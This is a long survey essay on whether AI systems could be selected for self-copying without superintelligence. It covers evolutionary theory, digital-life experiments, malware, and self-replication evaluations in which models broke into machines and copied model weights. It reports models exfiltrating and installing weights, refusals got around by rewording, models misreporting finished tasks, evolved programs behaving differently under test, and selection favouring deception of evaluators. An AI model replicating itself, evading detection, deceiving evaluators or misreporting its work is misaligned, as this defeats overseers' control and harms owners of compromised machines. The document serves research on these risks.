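# Could AI systems be selected for copying themselves without being superintelligent?

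## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of them. Charles Darwin set out the idea for plants and animals in 1859, and in 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler applied it to machines in his essay "Darwin among the Machines". In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote Butler's forecast that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world". In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the MIT finance researchers Lo and Zhao begin from a milder prediction in the same essay, that machines would probably treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Since 2023, AI researchers, evolutionary biologists and philosophers have debated the narrower question of whether selection among AI systems of roughly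 present-day ability could favour traits that lead to more copies.

Many of the best-known accounts of AI escaping human control begin with a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The system works out that it cannot reach its goals if someone switches it off, so it protects itself, gathers resources and perhaps installs copies of itself elsewhere. This argument, called instrumental convergence, holds that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a good enough planner will see a reason to do so. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds the argument weak and speculative, and regards natural selection as the proven way to get selfish creatures.

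Selection doesn't require planning, so it could cause trouble before AI becomes superintelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* (2021), an article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, similarly argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough for serious harm and that, as with ants and wasps, numbers and cooperation could matter more than any one machine's intelligence.

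The two routes also call for different precautions. Developers can test a model for dangerous intelligence before they release it. Selection depends on who can make copies, how much the copies differ and what determines which ones last. Those conditions could all arise even for a model that passed its tests.

### Copying, selection and intelligence

An AI system's ability to copy itself, selection for copying, and high intelligence can each occur without the others, though writers on the subject often conflate them.

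Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. A system has copying ability if it can do this when told to, and a copying tendency if it tries to do it without being told. Ordinary training could produce either, since a model that has learned to administer servers has learned most of what it needs to install itself on one. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited experiments in which current systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, some by breaking into other machines. All three consider the danger grave, but they added that this copying was "not yet a consequence of evolution".

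Copying can even prevent selection. The artificial-life researcher Hintze (2026) observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model which copies its own file produces exact duplicates, so selection has no differences to act on, however many copies the model makes. Selection can also happen without self-copying. Hintze gives the example of bus timetables, which cannot copy themselves. Planners improve them with genetic algorithms, programs that generate many variants, keep the best and vary those again.

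On intelligence, Boudry points to chess programs. People have selected them for strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. The example is limited because chess is a narrow skill, while a system that writes software and operates computers has the skills that copying requires. Still, chess programs show that people can select hard for ability without also producing a drive toward copying.

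People also confuse copying with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors that then do the same. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) states flatly that recursive self-improvement "is not replication". A laboratory could run a single system through a hundred rounds of improvement, replacing the old version each time, and end with one system.

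### What natural selection requires

The usual statement of the conditions comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heritability: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

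Fitness is the average number of surviving copies that a variant leaves per generation. In a simpler version from 1985, reprinted in Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". Godfrey-Smith reads them as a conditional, meaning that if a population meets them, we should expect it to evolve. People have to investigate whether a particular population meets them.

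Suppose neighbours copy a cake recipe from one another, and one cook adds more butter. Everyone who copies from that cook gets the extra butter too. Guests like the richer cake and ask for its recipe more often. Some years later, most copies in the neighbourhood call for the extra butter, though nobody set out to make that version common and the recipe itself did nothing.

Lewontin's conditions can apply to a recipe because they don't require genes. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes, other parts of the cell or culture. The conditions don't require competition for scarce supplies either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population.

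The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The New Replicators*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), that genes are special only because they are replicators, and that other replicators could evolve too. He later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes this definition and lists the three properties Dawkins gave replicators: longevity, fecundity (how fast they multiply) and copy-fidelity. The weights of an AI model, the file of numbers that makes it up, easily fit the definition. The file lasts as long as someone stores it, and a computer can copy it quickly and without error.

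One objection is that the file does none of the copying itself and needs computers, electricity and software that it did not make. But a gene also needs elaborate molecular machinery to be copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares that machinery to a photocopier, which does all the work while people care only about the page. Hintze similarly argues that a standard that excluded AI models for their dependence would exclude every known organism too, since a virus uses its host's entire metabolism and a human being needs a mate and amino acids from food.

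Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether selection needs replicators. Dawkins thought it does. Others require only reproduction, which allows a looser resemblance between parent and offspring. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) goes further, using simulations to argue that selection can act on things that do not reproduce. For AI, the disagreement matters mainly when developers train a new model from scratch, because the new model may closely resemble the old one without strictly being a copy of it.

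### A trait that spreads though nothing wants it to

Lewontin's article also describes an experiment that may be the clearest demonstration that selection requires no desires. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it. Once they added a single RNA molecule as a template, the mixture filled with copies. The enzyme sometimes miscopied the RNA, and some of the resulting mutants multiplied faster than the original.

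One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with the copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. If the two start in equal numbers with plenty of building blocks, the original doubles 10 times in 41 minutes and the mutant 20.5 times, so the mutant ends up ahead by about 1,400 to 1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the inherited resistance was an advantage only when the chemical was present.

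Strands of RNA multiply without wanting to. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), says genes have "interests" only in the sense that their future numbers depend on their effects. Lo and Zhao make a similar point about AI. Model lineages multiply as people deploy them, change through training and compete for computing power. These processes, they write, "need not involve any intention to reproduce"; the systems whose behaviour supports more copying become more common.

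### What there is to copy in an AI system

The dispute is mostly about large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of material. It changes the weights, and therefore the model's behaviour, but keeps most of what the model has already learned.

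A model on its own only produces text. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and turns its text into actions such as opening a file or running a program. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it pursue a task over many steps. Hintze explains that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent whose harness gives it access to a computer's command line could find the file that holds them, copy it and start a second instance.

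A replicating trait is any inherited feature of an AI system that raises the number of surviving copies of it, whether the system makes the copies or people do. The feature may be in the weights or in the harness. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to be pleasant to talk to, and more people download it as a result. Pleasantness is then a replicating trait if later versions keep it. An instruction in a harness that makes an agent leave a backup running on a second machine is also a replicating trait if people pass the harness on and the backups survive. The definition covers both harmless and alarming traits because selection can favor either kind.

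### The argument

The claim that AI systems could undergo selection for copying without being superintelligent comes down to four premises:

1. An AI system can copy itself, or people can copy it, without exceptional ability on its part.
2. Copies differ, and they pass their differences on.
3. Some of these inherited differences lead to more surviving copies.
4. Those who control copying do not remove them.

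Therefore replicating traits spread among AI systems, with no need for superintelligence or recursive self-improvement.

The premises on inheritance and survival are Lewontin's conditions, and the premise on copying supplies the reproduction which those conditions require. The premise on control is strictly redundant, because a variant that people reliably delete leaves few surviving copies and so fails the premise on survival. It is listed separately because much of the dispute is about it. The argument is also conditional in the way that Godfrey-Smith describes. Someone who accepts all four premises has little room to reject the conclusion, so the main disagreement is over whether AI systems satisfy them.

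There are reasons to doubt each premise. The premise on copying holds if human copying counts, since people already copy AI models all the time. It is much less certain if a system has to copy itself, and Hintze expects that current large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect. *Some Thoughts on AI* takes the strict view that machines cannot evolve to succeed humans until they can replicate completely without human help.

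Exact duplication and radical redesign both undermine the premise on inheritance, for opposite reasons. The neuroscientist Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, warns that an advanced AI might, in a single generation, design a successor that has little in common with it. The recursive self-improvement that many scenarios rely on could then weaken selection, which needs successors to resemble their parents.

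The premise on survival can fail because copying can reduce a system's chances of survival. A system that uses computing time to copy itself has less for the work that people keep it for, and its owners may delete it if they notice. The premise on control covers whether they would notice and whether anyone could act. On this question, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in a *PNAS* paper published in April 2026, distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which AI systems multiply, as farmers do with cattle, from an ecosystem scenario, in which open competition decides.

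The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. A trait spreads when its share of the population rises, which can happen while the population shrinks. The number of copies grows only if the reproduction number, the average number of new working copies that each copy produces before its removal, is above 1. A trait that spreads also need not be harmful, since a tendency to be useful can spread. Boudry and Friederich caution that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Drawing on Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian, depending on factors such as how accurately individuals copy and how much intelligent designers steer the changes. A population might meet all three conditions and still behave very little like wild animals or bacteria.

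The current dispute began when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armed forces would favour selfish AI systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that AI development is moving toward the ecosystem scenario and want strict central control over replication. Boudry and Friederich answer that people are domesticating AI, much as they domesticated dogs, and that the serious danger would come only if AI systems began to reproduce without supervision. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, selection can favour AI systems that help people, as long as those systems need people to restore them after failures and people can tell which ones have helped. Harris models AI systems that design their successors while humans allocate the computing power, and finds that selection will favour deception alongside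 real ability if deceiving the evaluators gets a system more computing power. Hintze bred very small language models and found that they can evolve, but doubts that large models that copy their own weights are on a path to doing the same.

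## Simple programs that copy themselves, and which of them evolve

The premise that copying takes no exceptional ability is the easiest of the four to test, because people have written self-copying programs for decades. None of these programs has anything like intelligence, and many copy themselves very well. Far fewer evolve. Comparing the programs that evolve with those that don't shows what else is needed, besides an ability to copy, for selection to change a population much.

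### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs compete to copy themselves. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described the system, and a second paper, Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, gives most of the measurements. He put a single hand-written program, 80 instructions long, into a memory with room for about 60,000. (An instruction is one elementary operation, such as adding one to a number.) Ray called this program the ancestor. He had written it to help him debug the simulator, and copying itself was all it could do:

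1. It finds the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves an empty block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It splits off the block, which starts running as a separate program, and then goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 steps of computation and each later one 813. The copies compete for memory and for processor time, which the simulator hands out in short turns. Once programs fill 80% of memory, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts deleting them, broadly the oldest first, though programs whose instructions fail move up the queue. About 375 copies of the ancestor filled memory to that level, and from then on new programs needed space left by deleted ones.

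Ray also designed the simulator to make errors. It flips a random bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so a program of 80 instructions produces an altered copy roughly once in 12 to 31 births. It also flips bits anywhere in memory at a lower rate, and occasionally an instruction gives a slightly wrong result. Variation, inheritance and unequal survival were therefore all present from the start, and Ray set no goal for the programs.

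Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. Ray traced how a single flipped bit can produce one by turning the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring lack the copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce on their own, but Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so they run the copying routine of any neighbour close enough in memory. They are little more than half the ancestor's length, so copying them takes less time. When parasites crowd out their hosts, most parasites no longer have a copying routine within reach and die off, and the hosts recover.

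The parasite lost its copying ability and, with hosts nearby, left more copies than they did. Losing the routine was itself a replicating trait. Over about a billion steps Ray saw a whole series of such exploits and defences:

| Length in instructions | Program | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Ran its own copying routine |
| 45 | Parasite | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
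| 79 | Resistant host | Copied itself, while the 45-instruction parasites around it died out |
| 51 | Later parasite | Reproduced among the resistant hosts |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Took over parasites' processor time and used it to copy itself |
| 61 | "Social" program | Could copy itself only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Cheat | Sat between social programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next |

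In Ray's other runs, the smallest self-copier that evolved had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps per copy, against the ancestor's 839, making it 5.75 times as efficient. Some runs stopped improving at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray let them continue. After one run of 15 billion steps, he found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. Populations often died out when mutations hit half or more of the individuals in each generation. Improvement was fastest when mutations hit one in four.

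### What selection for copying removes and what it builds

Tierra's smallest programs had lost most of their ancestor's code, and RNA shrank in a similar way in 1967, in another of Spiegelman's test-tube experiments. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman mixed the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with the enzyme that copies it. They then moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube of ingredients, and repeated this for 74 rounds. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the RNA got shorter and copied faster as the rounds went on. By the end it had lost all three of its original genes but kept the short sequence that the enzyme recognises. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* explains that shorter strands took over because the enzyme finished copying them sooner.

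Reviews disagree about the sizes. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 units to 218, a loss of 95%, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* reports a drop from 3,300 to 470, a loss of 86%. In a bacterium the virus needs its genes, for instance to build its protein coat, but in the tube the experimenters supplied everything the RNA needed, so the genes were only extra length to copy. Selection for copying can therefore make the things being copied simpler and less capable. An AI lineage that spread purely because it was easy to copy might well end up smaller and worse at most tasks.

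The result changes when some other ability lets a program make more copies. Avida, a later system in the style of Tierra, also starts from a hand-written self-copying program, but programs that solve logic puzzles get more processor time and so copy themselves faster. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used digital organisms of this kind to study how complex abilities could arise through mutation and selection alone. The organisms evolved complex functions by building on simpler ones that had evolved earlier. Some mutations that were harmful when they first appeared later served as steps toward these functions. Complex functions evolved in separate populations and in different environments, but they depended on mutation being able to produce the simpler ones.

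Similar things happen with small neural networks, which are closer to today's AI. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, placed networks in a row of 32 cells, where each had to balance a pole on a moving cart. A network died when its pole fell. While it lived, it had a chance at every time step of putting a slightly mutated copy of itself into an empty neighbouring cell. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. Some time after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped its pole, and its descendants soon filled the row.

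Schmidgall and Hays then tried the method on old video games. In Pong, where a network died if its opponent scored, the population settled on a paddle position that kept the rally going forever. In Space Invaders, the networks shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire, because clearing the screen would have ended the game and killed them. In both games, the networks evolved to survive by not winning. The experimenters built copying into the system, so these results are evidence about how selection acts on copies, but they don't explain how copying begins.

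### Copying that starts from random code

Ray and the builders of Avida wrote their first self-copying programs by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) examines whether self-copying could start without a programmer writing the first copier. The experiment began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and split the result back into two. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran, and nothing rewarded any particular behaviour.

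In 1,000 runs of this experiment, self-copying programs took over the memory in about 40% within 16,000 rounds. To check whether luck in the starting material could explain this, the researchers stopped the runs after 128 rounds and found takeovers in only 3 out of 1,000. Turning off random mutation made little difference to how often takeovers happened. They concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs kept rewriting themselves and one another. When they planted one working copier in a random memory, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. A new copier's partner may overwrite it before it has made many copies, so most lineages end early even when the copying works.

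Two years later, some of the same researchers revised their explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects an individual copier when it first appears, whereas the earlier work could detect copiers only once they had taken over. With the original set-up, they checked about 5 million programs on average before finding a copier. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million, but drawing strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000, and a small further adjustment cut that to 94,000. Random sampling therefore finds copiers faster than the interacting programs do, provided that instructions are common enough. Interaction helps copiers spread. When the researchers limited how far programs could assemble longer strings from pieces copied earlier, copiers still appeared but did not take over.

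Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and a variant of it. The shortest copier they could write by hand was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in the variant. Neither language produced a copier in billions of executions, although hand-written copiers often took over when the researchers added one. In a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest possible copier matters a great deal, though they doubt that it is the only factor.

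### Copying and problem-solving in 32 bytes

A self-copying program that appears by chance does nothing except copy. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a program can also become good at something else. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, an old 8-bit microprocessor, and divided them among 32 grids. Each grid had its own arithmetic problem, which was to compute a formula such as n² + n for a number n from 0 to 15. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so for all but the simplest formulas a program has to multiply by repeated addition.

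In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of getting one random new byte. The simulator then tested programs on three numbers. Those that failed had a 30% chance of running together with a partner, and those that passed had a chance of up to 100%, with a deduction for slow ones. The partner was nearly always a neighbour, but 5% of the time it could come from any grid. Solving the problem gave a program more chances to run its own copying code, if it had any, but never produced a copy by itself.

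Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and do arithmetic. The first copiers to spread used pairs of instructions that each moved two bytes, so copying 32 bytes took up the whole program. The number of solved problems fell as these copiers displaced programs that could do arithmetic. More compact copiers then replaced them, using a built-in Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The version the researchers tested needed only four bytes. This left room for other code, and the number of solved problems began to climb again.

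Compact copiers also survive damage better. In the four-byte version, the copying instruction reproduces the other 28 bytes whatever they contain, so a random change to one byte falls outside the copying code seven times out of eight. New code can therefore evolve in those bytes without the program losing its ability to reproduce. Compact copiers eventually took over even when the researchers removed the arithmetic problems, though more slowly. When the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction, programs evolved a longer copying loop instead. Without problems to solve, that loop had not finished replacing the old copiers after ten million rounds.

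The programs solved hard problems by building on solutions to easier ones, much as programs had in Avida. When no programs moved between grids, they solved only formulas without squares or cubes. When the researchers instead had all 524,288 programs work on one problem at a time, they solved at most 15 of the 32, all among the simplest. They did far better when a small number of programs moved between grids, because a solution to one problem could be the starting point for the next.

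In a few populations, 32-byte programs evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. The simulator left a particular memory slot at zero when programs ran together, but during tests it put the input number there, which was almost never zero. These programs checked the slot and copied themselves if it held zero. Otherwise they stopped early, which avoided the deduction for running time. This behavior evolved through selection alone, and the programs had no representation of what a test is.

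Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the simulator did all the copying. Programs in it solved more of the hard problems, since they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and never produced a botched copy. AI models that people copy are in a similar position. They need not use any of their capacity to reproduce, and selection among them acts entirely on whatever makes people want another copy.

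### Why computer worms have adapted so little

All of these experiments ran in purpose-built simulators. Outside simulators, the self-copying software with the longest record is computer viruses, which attach themselves to other programs or documents, and worms, which spread over networks on their own. Both have circulated since the 1980s, and new kinds have often caused epidemics. Boudry, replying to a reader's comment on one of his essays, called them "a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". Despite having billions of machines to infect, they have not taken over the internet or come close to bringing down civilisation. He expects much the same of an AI system that escapes control. It would permanently fight a security industry that keeps adapting to it, and neither side would win decisively.

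That is good evidence about software that copies itself but weaker evidence about software that evolves, because worms have changed very little except where people changed them.

The first reason is that the copies are normally exact, which is also the reason Hintze gave for language models that duplicate their own files. Many worms do rewrite their code each time they spread, and Boudry describes worms as "constantly mutating". But Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) point out in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that this rewriting changes only how the program looks to a scanner, not what it does. Security software that recognises the behaviour therefore stops every version.

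The second reason is that ordinary machine code rarely survives a random change. Ray thought that the share of possible programs that work in real machine languages was "virtually zero", and he designed Tierra's language to avoid the problem. Many real processors use 32-bit instructions, so more than four billion are possible. Tierra's language has 32 instructions of five bits each, so flipping any bit produces another valid instruction. Its programs also locate code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses, so a small shift in position need not break them. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the share of mutations that leave a program working at between several percent and tens of percent in languages designed for artificial life, and at a fraction of one percent in the x86 code that ordinary PCs run.

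The third reason is that people supply the improvements. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, human beings had engineered all of them. Malware as a whole has changed enormously. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of these changes, driven by antivirus software and competition between malicious programs, to the replacement of one community of plants and animals by another. This is a kind of selection, because malware writers can learn from what gets past the scanners. But the writers add the new features, and a worm left to itself stays much as it was.

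Ray concluded in 1991 that viruses and worms were "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". He still kept his own programs inside a simulated computer, partly because he worried that self-copying programs evolving on real machines might be hard to eradicate.

Iliopoulos and colleagues think that malware could evolve, based on a handful of accidents. A random corruption in one copy of a virus called CIH left its copying intact and hid it from most scanners. An error in Microsoft Word produced thousands of damaged variants of viruses written as document macros, and many of these could still spread as long as one copying command survived. When two such viruses infected the same document, their code sometimes mixed. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that malware could get around the fragility of machine code by picking up whole working pieces from the software around it, much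 as bacteria pick up genes from one another. They also don't see time as an obstacle. One laboratory population of bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they estimate that a computer virus could go through that many within weeks.

The accidents did produce variants that could still copy themselves, and in at least the case of CIH, the change helped a variant escape. None of them shows improvements accumulating. Iliopoulos and colleagues concede that self-evolving malware had yet to appear, apart from some failed attempts, and that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology. But their argument limits what Boudry can conclude from worms, because its reason why past worms would not have evolved may not apply to other kinds of software.

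Self-copying requires no intelligence and, in favourable surroundings, very little code. On a processor with a block-copy instruction, four bytes are enough for a program to copy itself over an adjacent one. RNA needs only a short recognition sequence to be copied if someone supplies the enzyme. The premise that self-copying doesn't require superintelligence is therefore sound in general, but how much ability it takes depends on how much the surroundings supply.

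Cumulative adaptation is harder because each change has to leave a copy that still works. Suppose an improvement takes three random changes in a row. If one change in five leaves the program able to copy itself, which is within the range that Iliopoulos and colleagues regard as ideal for evolution, one lineage in 125 survives all three. If the figure is one in 500, as it might be for ordinary machine code, one lineage in 125 million does. The odds would be much better for software that tolerates more changes, possibly including the worms made of text that spread between language models.

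## How capable an AI system must be to copy itself

On the right processor, a program of just four bytes can copy itself. A language model needs far more storage, because its weights take up anywhere from a few gigabytes to hundreds. All but the smallest models also need a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does the arithmetic for AI. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether current models can set up copies of themselves.

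Most of the tests measure whether a model can copy itself, not whether it tends to, because researchers tell it to do so. Ability is poor evidence of tendency, just as a locksmith's ability to open your front door is poor evidence that he will try. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between capability and propensity in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, and state that they measured only capability.

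### What a system has to do

In general terms, self-replication takes four steps:

1. Obtain a machine that can run the model.
2. Move the weights and the harness onto it.
3. Start the copy, which means installing the software that runs the model and checking that it answers.
4. Stay in operation, in spite of the machine's owner, security staff and unpaid bills.

The difficulty of each step depends on where the system starts. It might rent a machine, break into one, or be given one. An open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, can download them from a public site. Claude or GPT, whose weights are not public, would first have to get them off its developer's servers. Hintze considered whether a model could avoid moving its weights by training its offspring on samples of its own output, and concluded that this is technically and economically out of reach for large models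 at present.

Tests also differ in what they count as success. The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) rates models separately on replication and persistence, because its definition requires copying that lasts and can be repeated in different computing environments. Most of the experiments below would score well on replication but barely test persistence.

### Copying onto a machine that is already open

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published an early test in December 2024. They gave two open-weight models instructions to replicate and a harness that let them operate a computer. One model, from Meta, had 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and the other, from Alibaba, had 72 billion. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10. The models explored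 the computer, identified their own components, made a plan and carried it out. When they hit missing files or conflicting software, they often dealt with the problem themselves, sometimes by shutting down other programs or restarting the machine.

The same group, Pan and colleagues, reported in 2025 that a model with only 32 billion parameters copied itself successfully 70% of the time. The model again had direct access to the machine it was copying itself to. Air and colleagues cite this result as showing that open-weight models could replicate themselves. *Resource acquisition*, an online reference entry on AI governance, gives a total of 11 out of 32 systems able to self-replicate.

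This copying mostly required the skills of a competent system administrator: locating files, moving them, installing a program and reading error messages. The online critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* accepts that the Fudan system copied its weights and harness and adapted to errors. It also argues that the system fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that there are several "red lines" rather than one.

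### Testing the parts separately

Direct access removes some of the hardest steps. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to measure those steps one at a time in *RepliBench*, published in 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover getting hold of model weights, deploying onto new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping control of a machine for long periods. In one family, a model must set up a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and the copy must then do the same.

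The best model in the trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. The scoring was generous because each score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that completes a task 7% of the time would score about 52%.

Models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting suitable computers from a cloud provider or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They never passed the identity checks that banks run on new customers, and they struggled to build a deployment that would keep running or to get model weights past realistic defences. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some reported finishing tasks they had not started, and others noticed that the setting was simulated and refused to go on.

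UK AISI reasoned that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate in the real world, while a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. On that basis, it judged that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, rates the case for autonomous replication "weakly plausible" based on the 2025 Fudan study and "weakly implausible" based on UK AISI's *RepliBench*. The studies conflict less than those labels imply, because Fudan's researchers tested whether a model can install itself on an open machine, while UK AISI tested the steps before and after that. Neither study showed a system that kept replicating through a realistic series of obstacles.

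### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested more of the steps together. They set up a host machine holding a model's weights and a target machine running a web application with one deliberate weakness. The model received a single prompt telling it to break into the target and set up a full copy there, and nobody helped it afterwards. A run succeeded if the copy on the target answered requests.

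Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT could not copy theirs, which stay on company servers. The researchers instead had them install the weights of a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. The percentages below exclude runs in which a model refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the target | Moved the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
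| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 broke into the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only 2. The gains over the next nine months came almost entirely in the routine work of moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33% of runs. Size mattered less than training. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters never produced a copy, while its successor of the same size did in 13% of runs, and the model with 27 billion parameters did better than the one with 122 billion.

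Counting refusals as failures lowers the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 33% to 27%, Opus 4.6's from 81% to 72%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. But refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the task could get around them. Anyone with an open model's weights can also remove its safety training by fine-tuning.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most skilled copier in the study, but all the copies it made were of Qwen. Copying Qwen would not have spread Opus or its copying skill, so it would not have led to selection for that skill. Qwen's position resembles that of the parasites in Ray's simulated computer, which multiplied by running their neighbours' copying code.

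Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. With the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, 19% of runs succeeded in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each round involved a different weakness, and the researchers started each new round from a saved working copy. At those rates, three successes in a row without that help or any retries would happen about once in a thousand tries.

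The 27-billion-parameter model nevertheless completed a chain of copies on ordinary rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one prompt on the first machine, it set up a copy on the second, which copied itself to the third, which copied itself to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the chain with the last copy still working. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but gives no success rate.

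The conditions were favourable to copying. Each target had a single simple weakness and kept its login details where real web applications rarely do. There was no firewall, intrusion detection or other defence. In the prompt, the researchers named the target and told the model to copy itself, so no model had to find a victim or decide to replicate. The targets also had suitable graphics processors and room for the weights, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. Few servers on the public internet have such processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

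The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly thinks detection would be another obstacle. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Hintze also expects copying large models to be conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine wherever people do machine learning, that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, and that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. O'Reilly's point is strongest for ordinary office networks. But most machines that can run a model of that size are in places where large transfers are normal, so the reply is somewhat convincing for those machines.

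### Smaller models and cheaper machines

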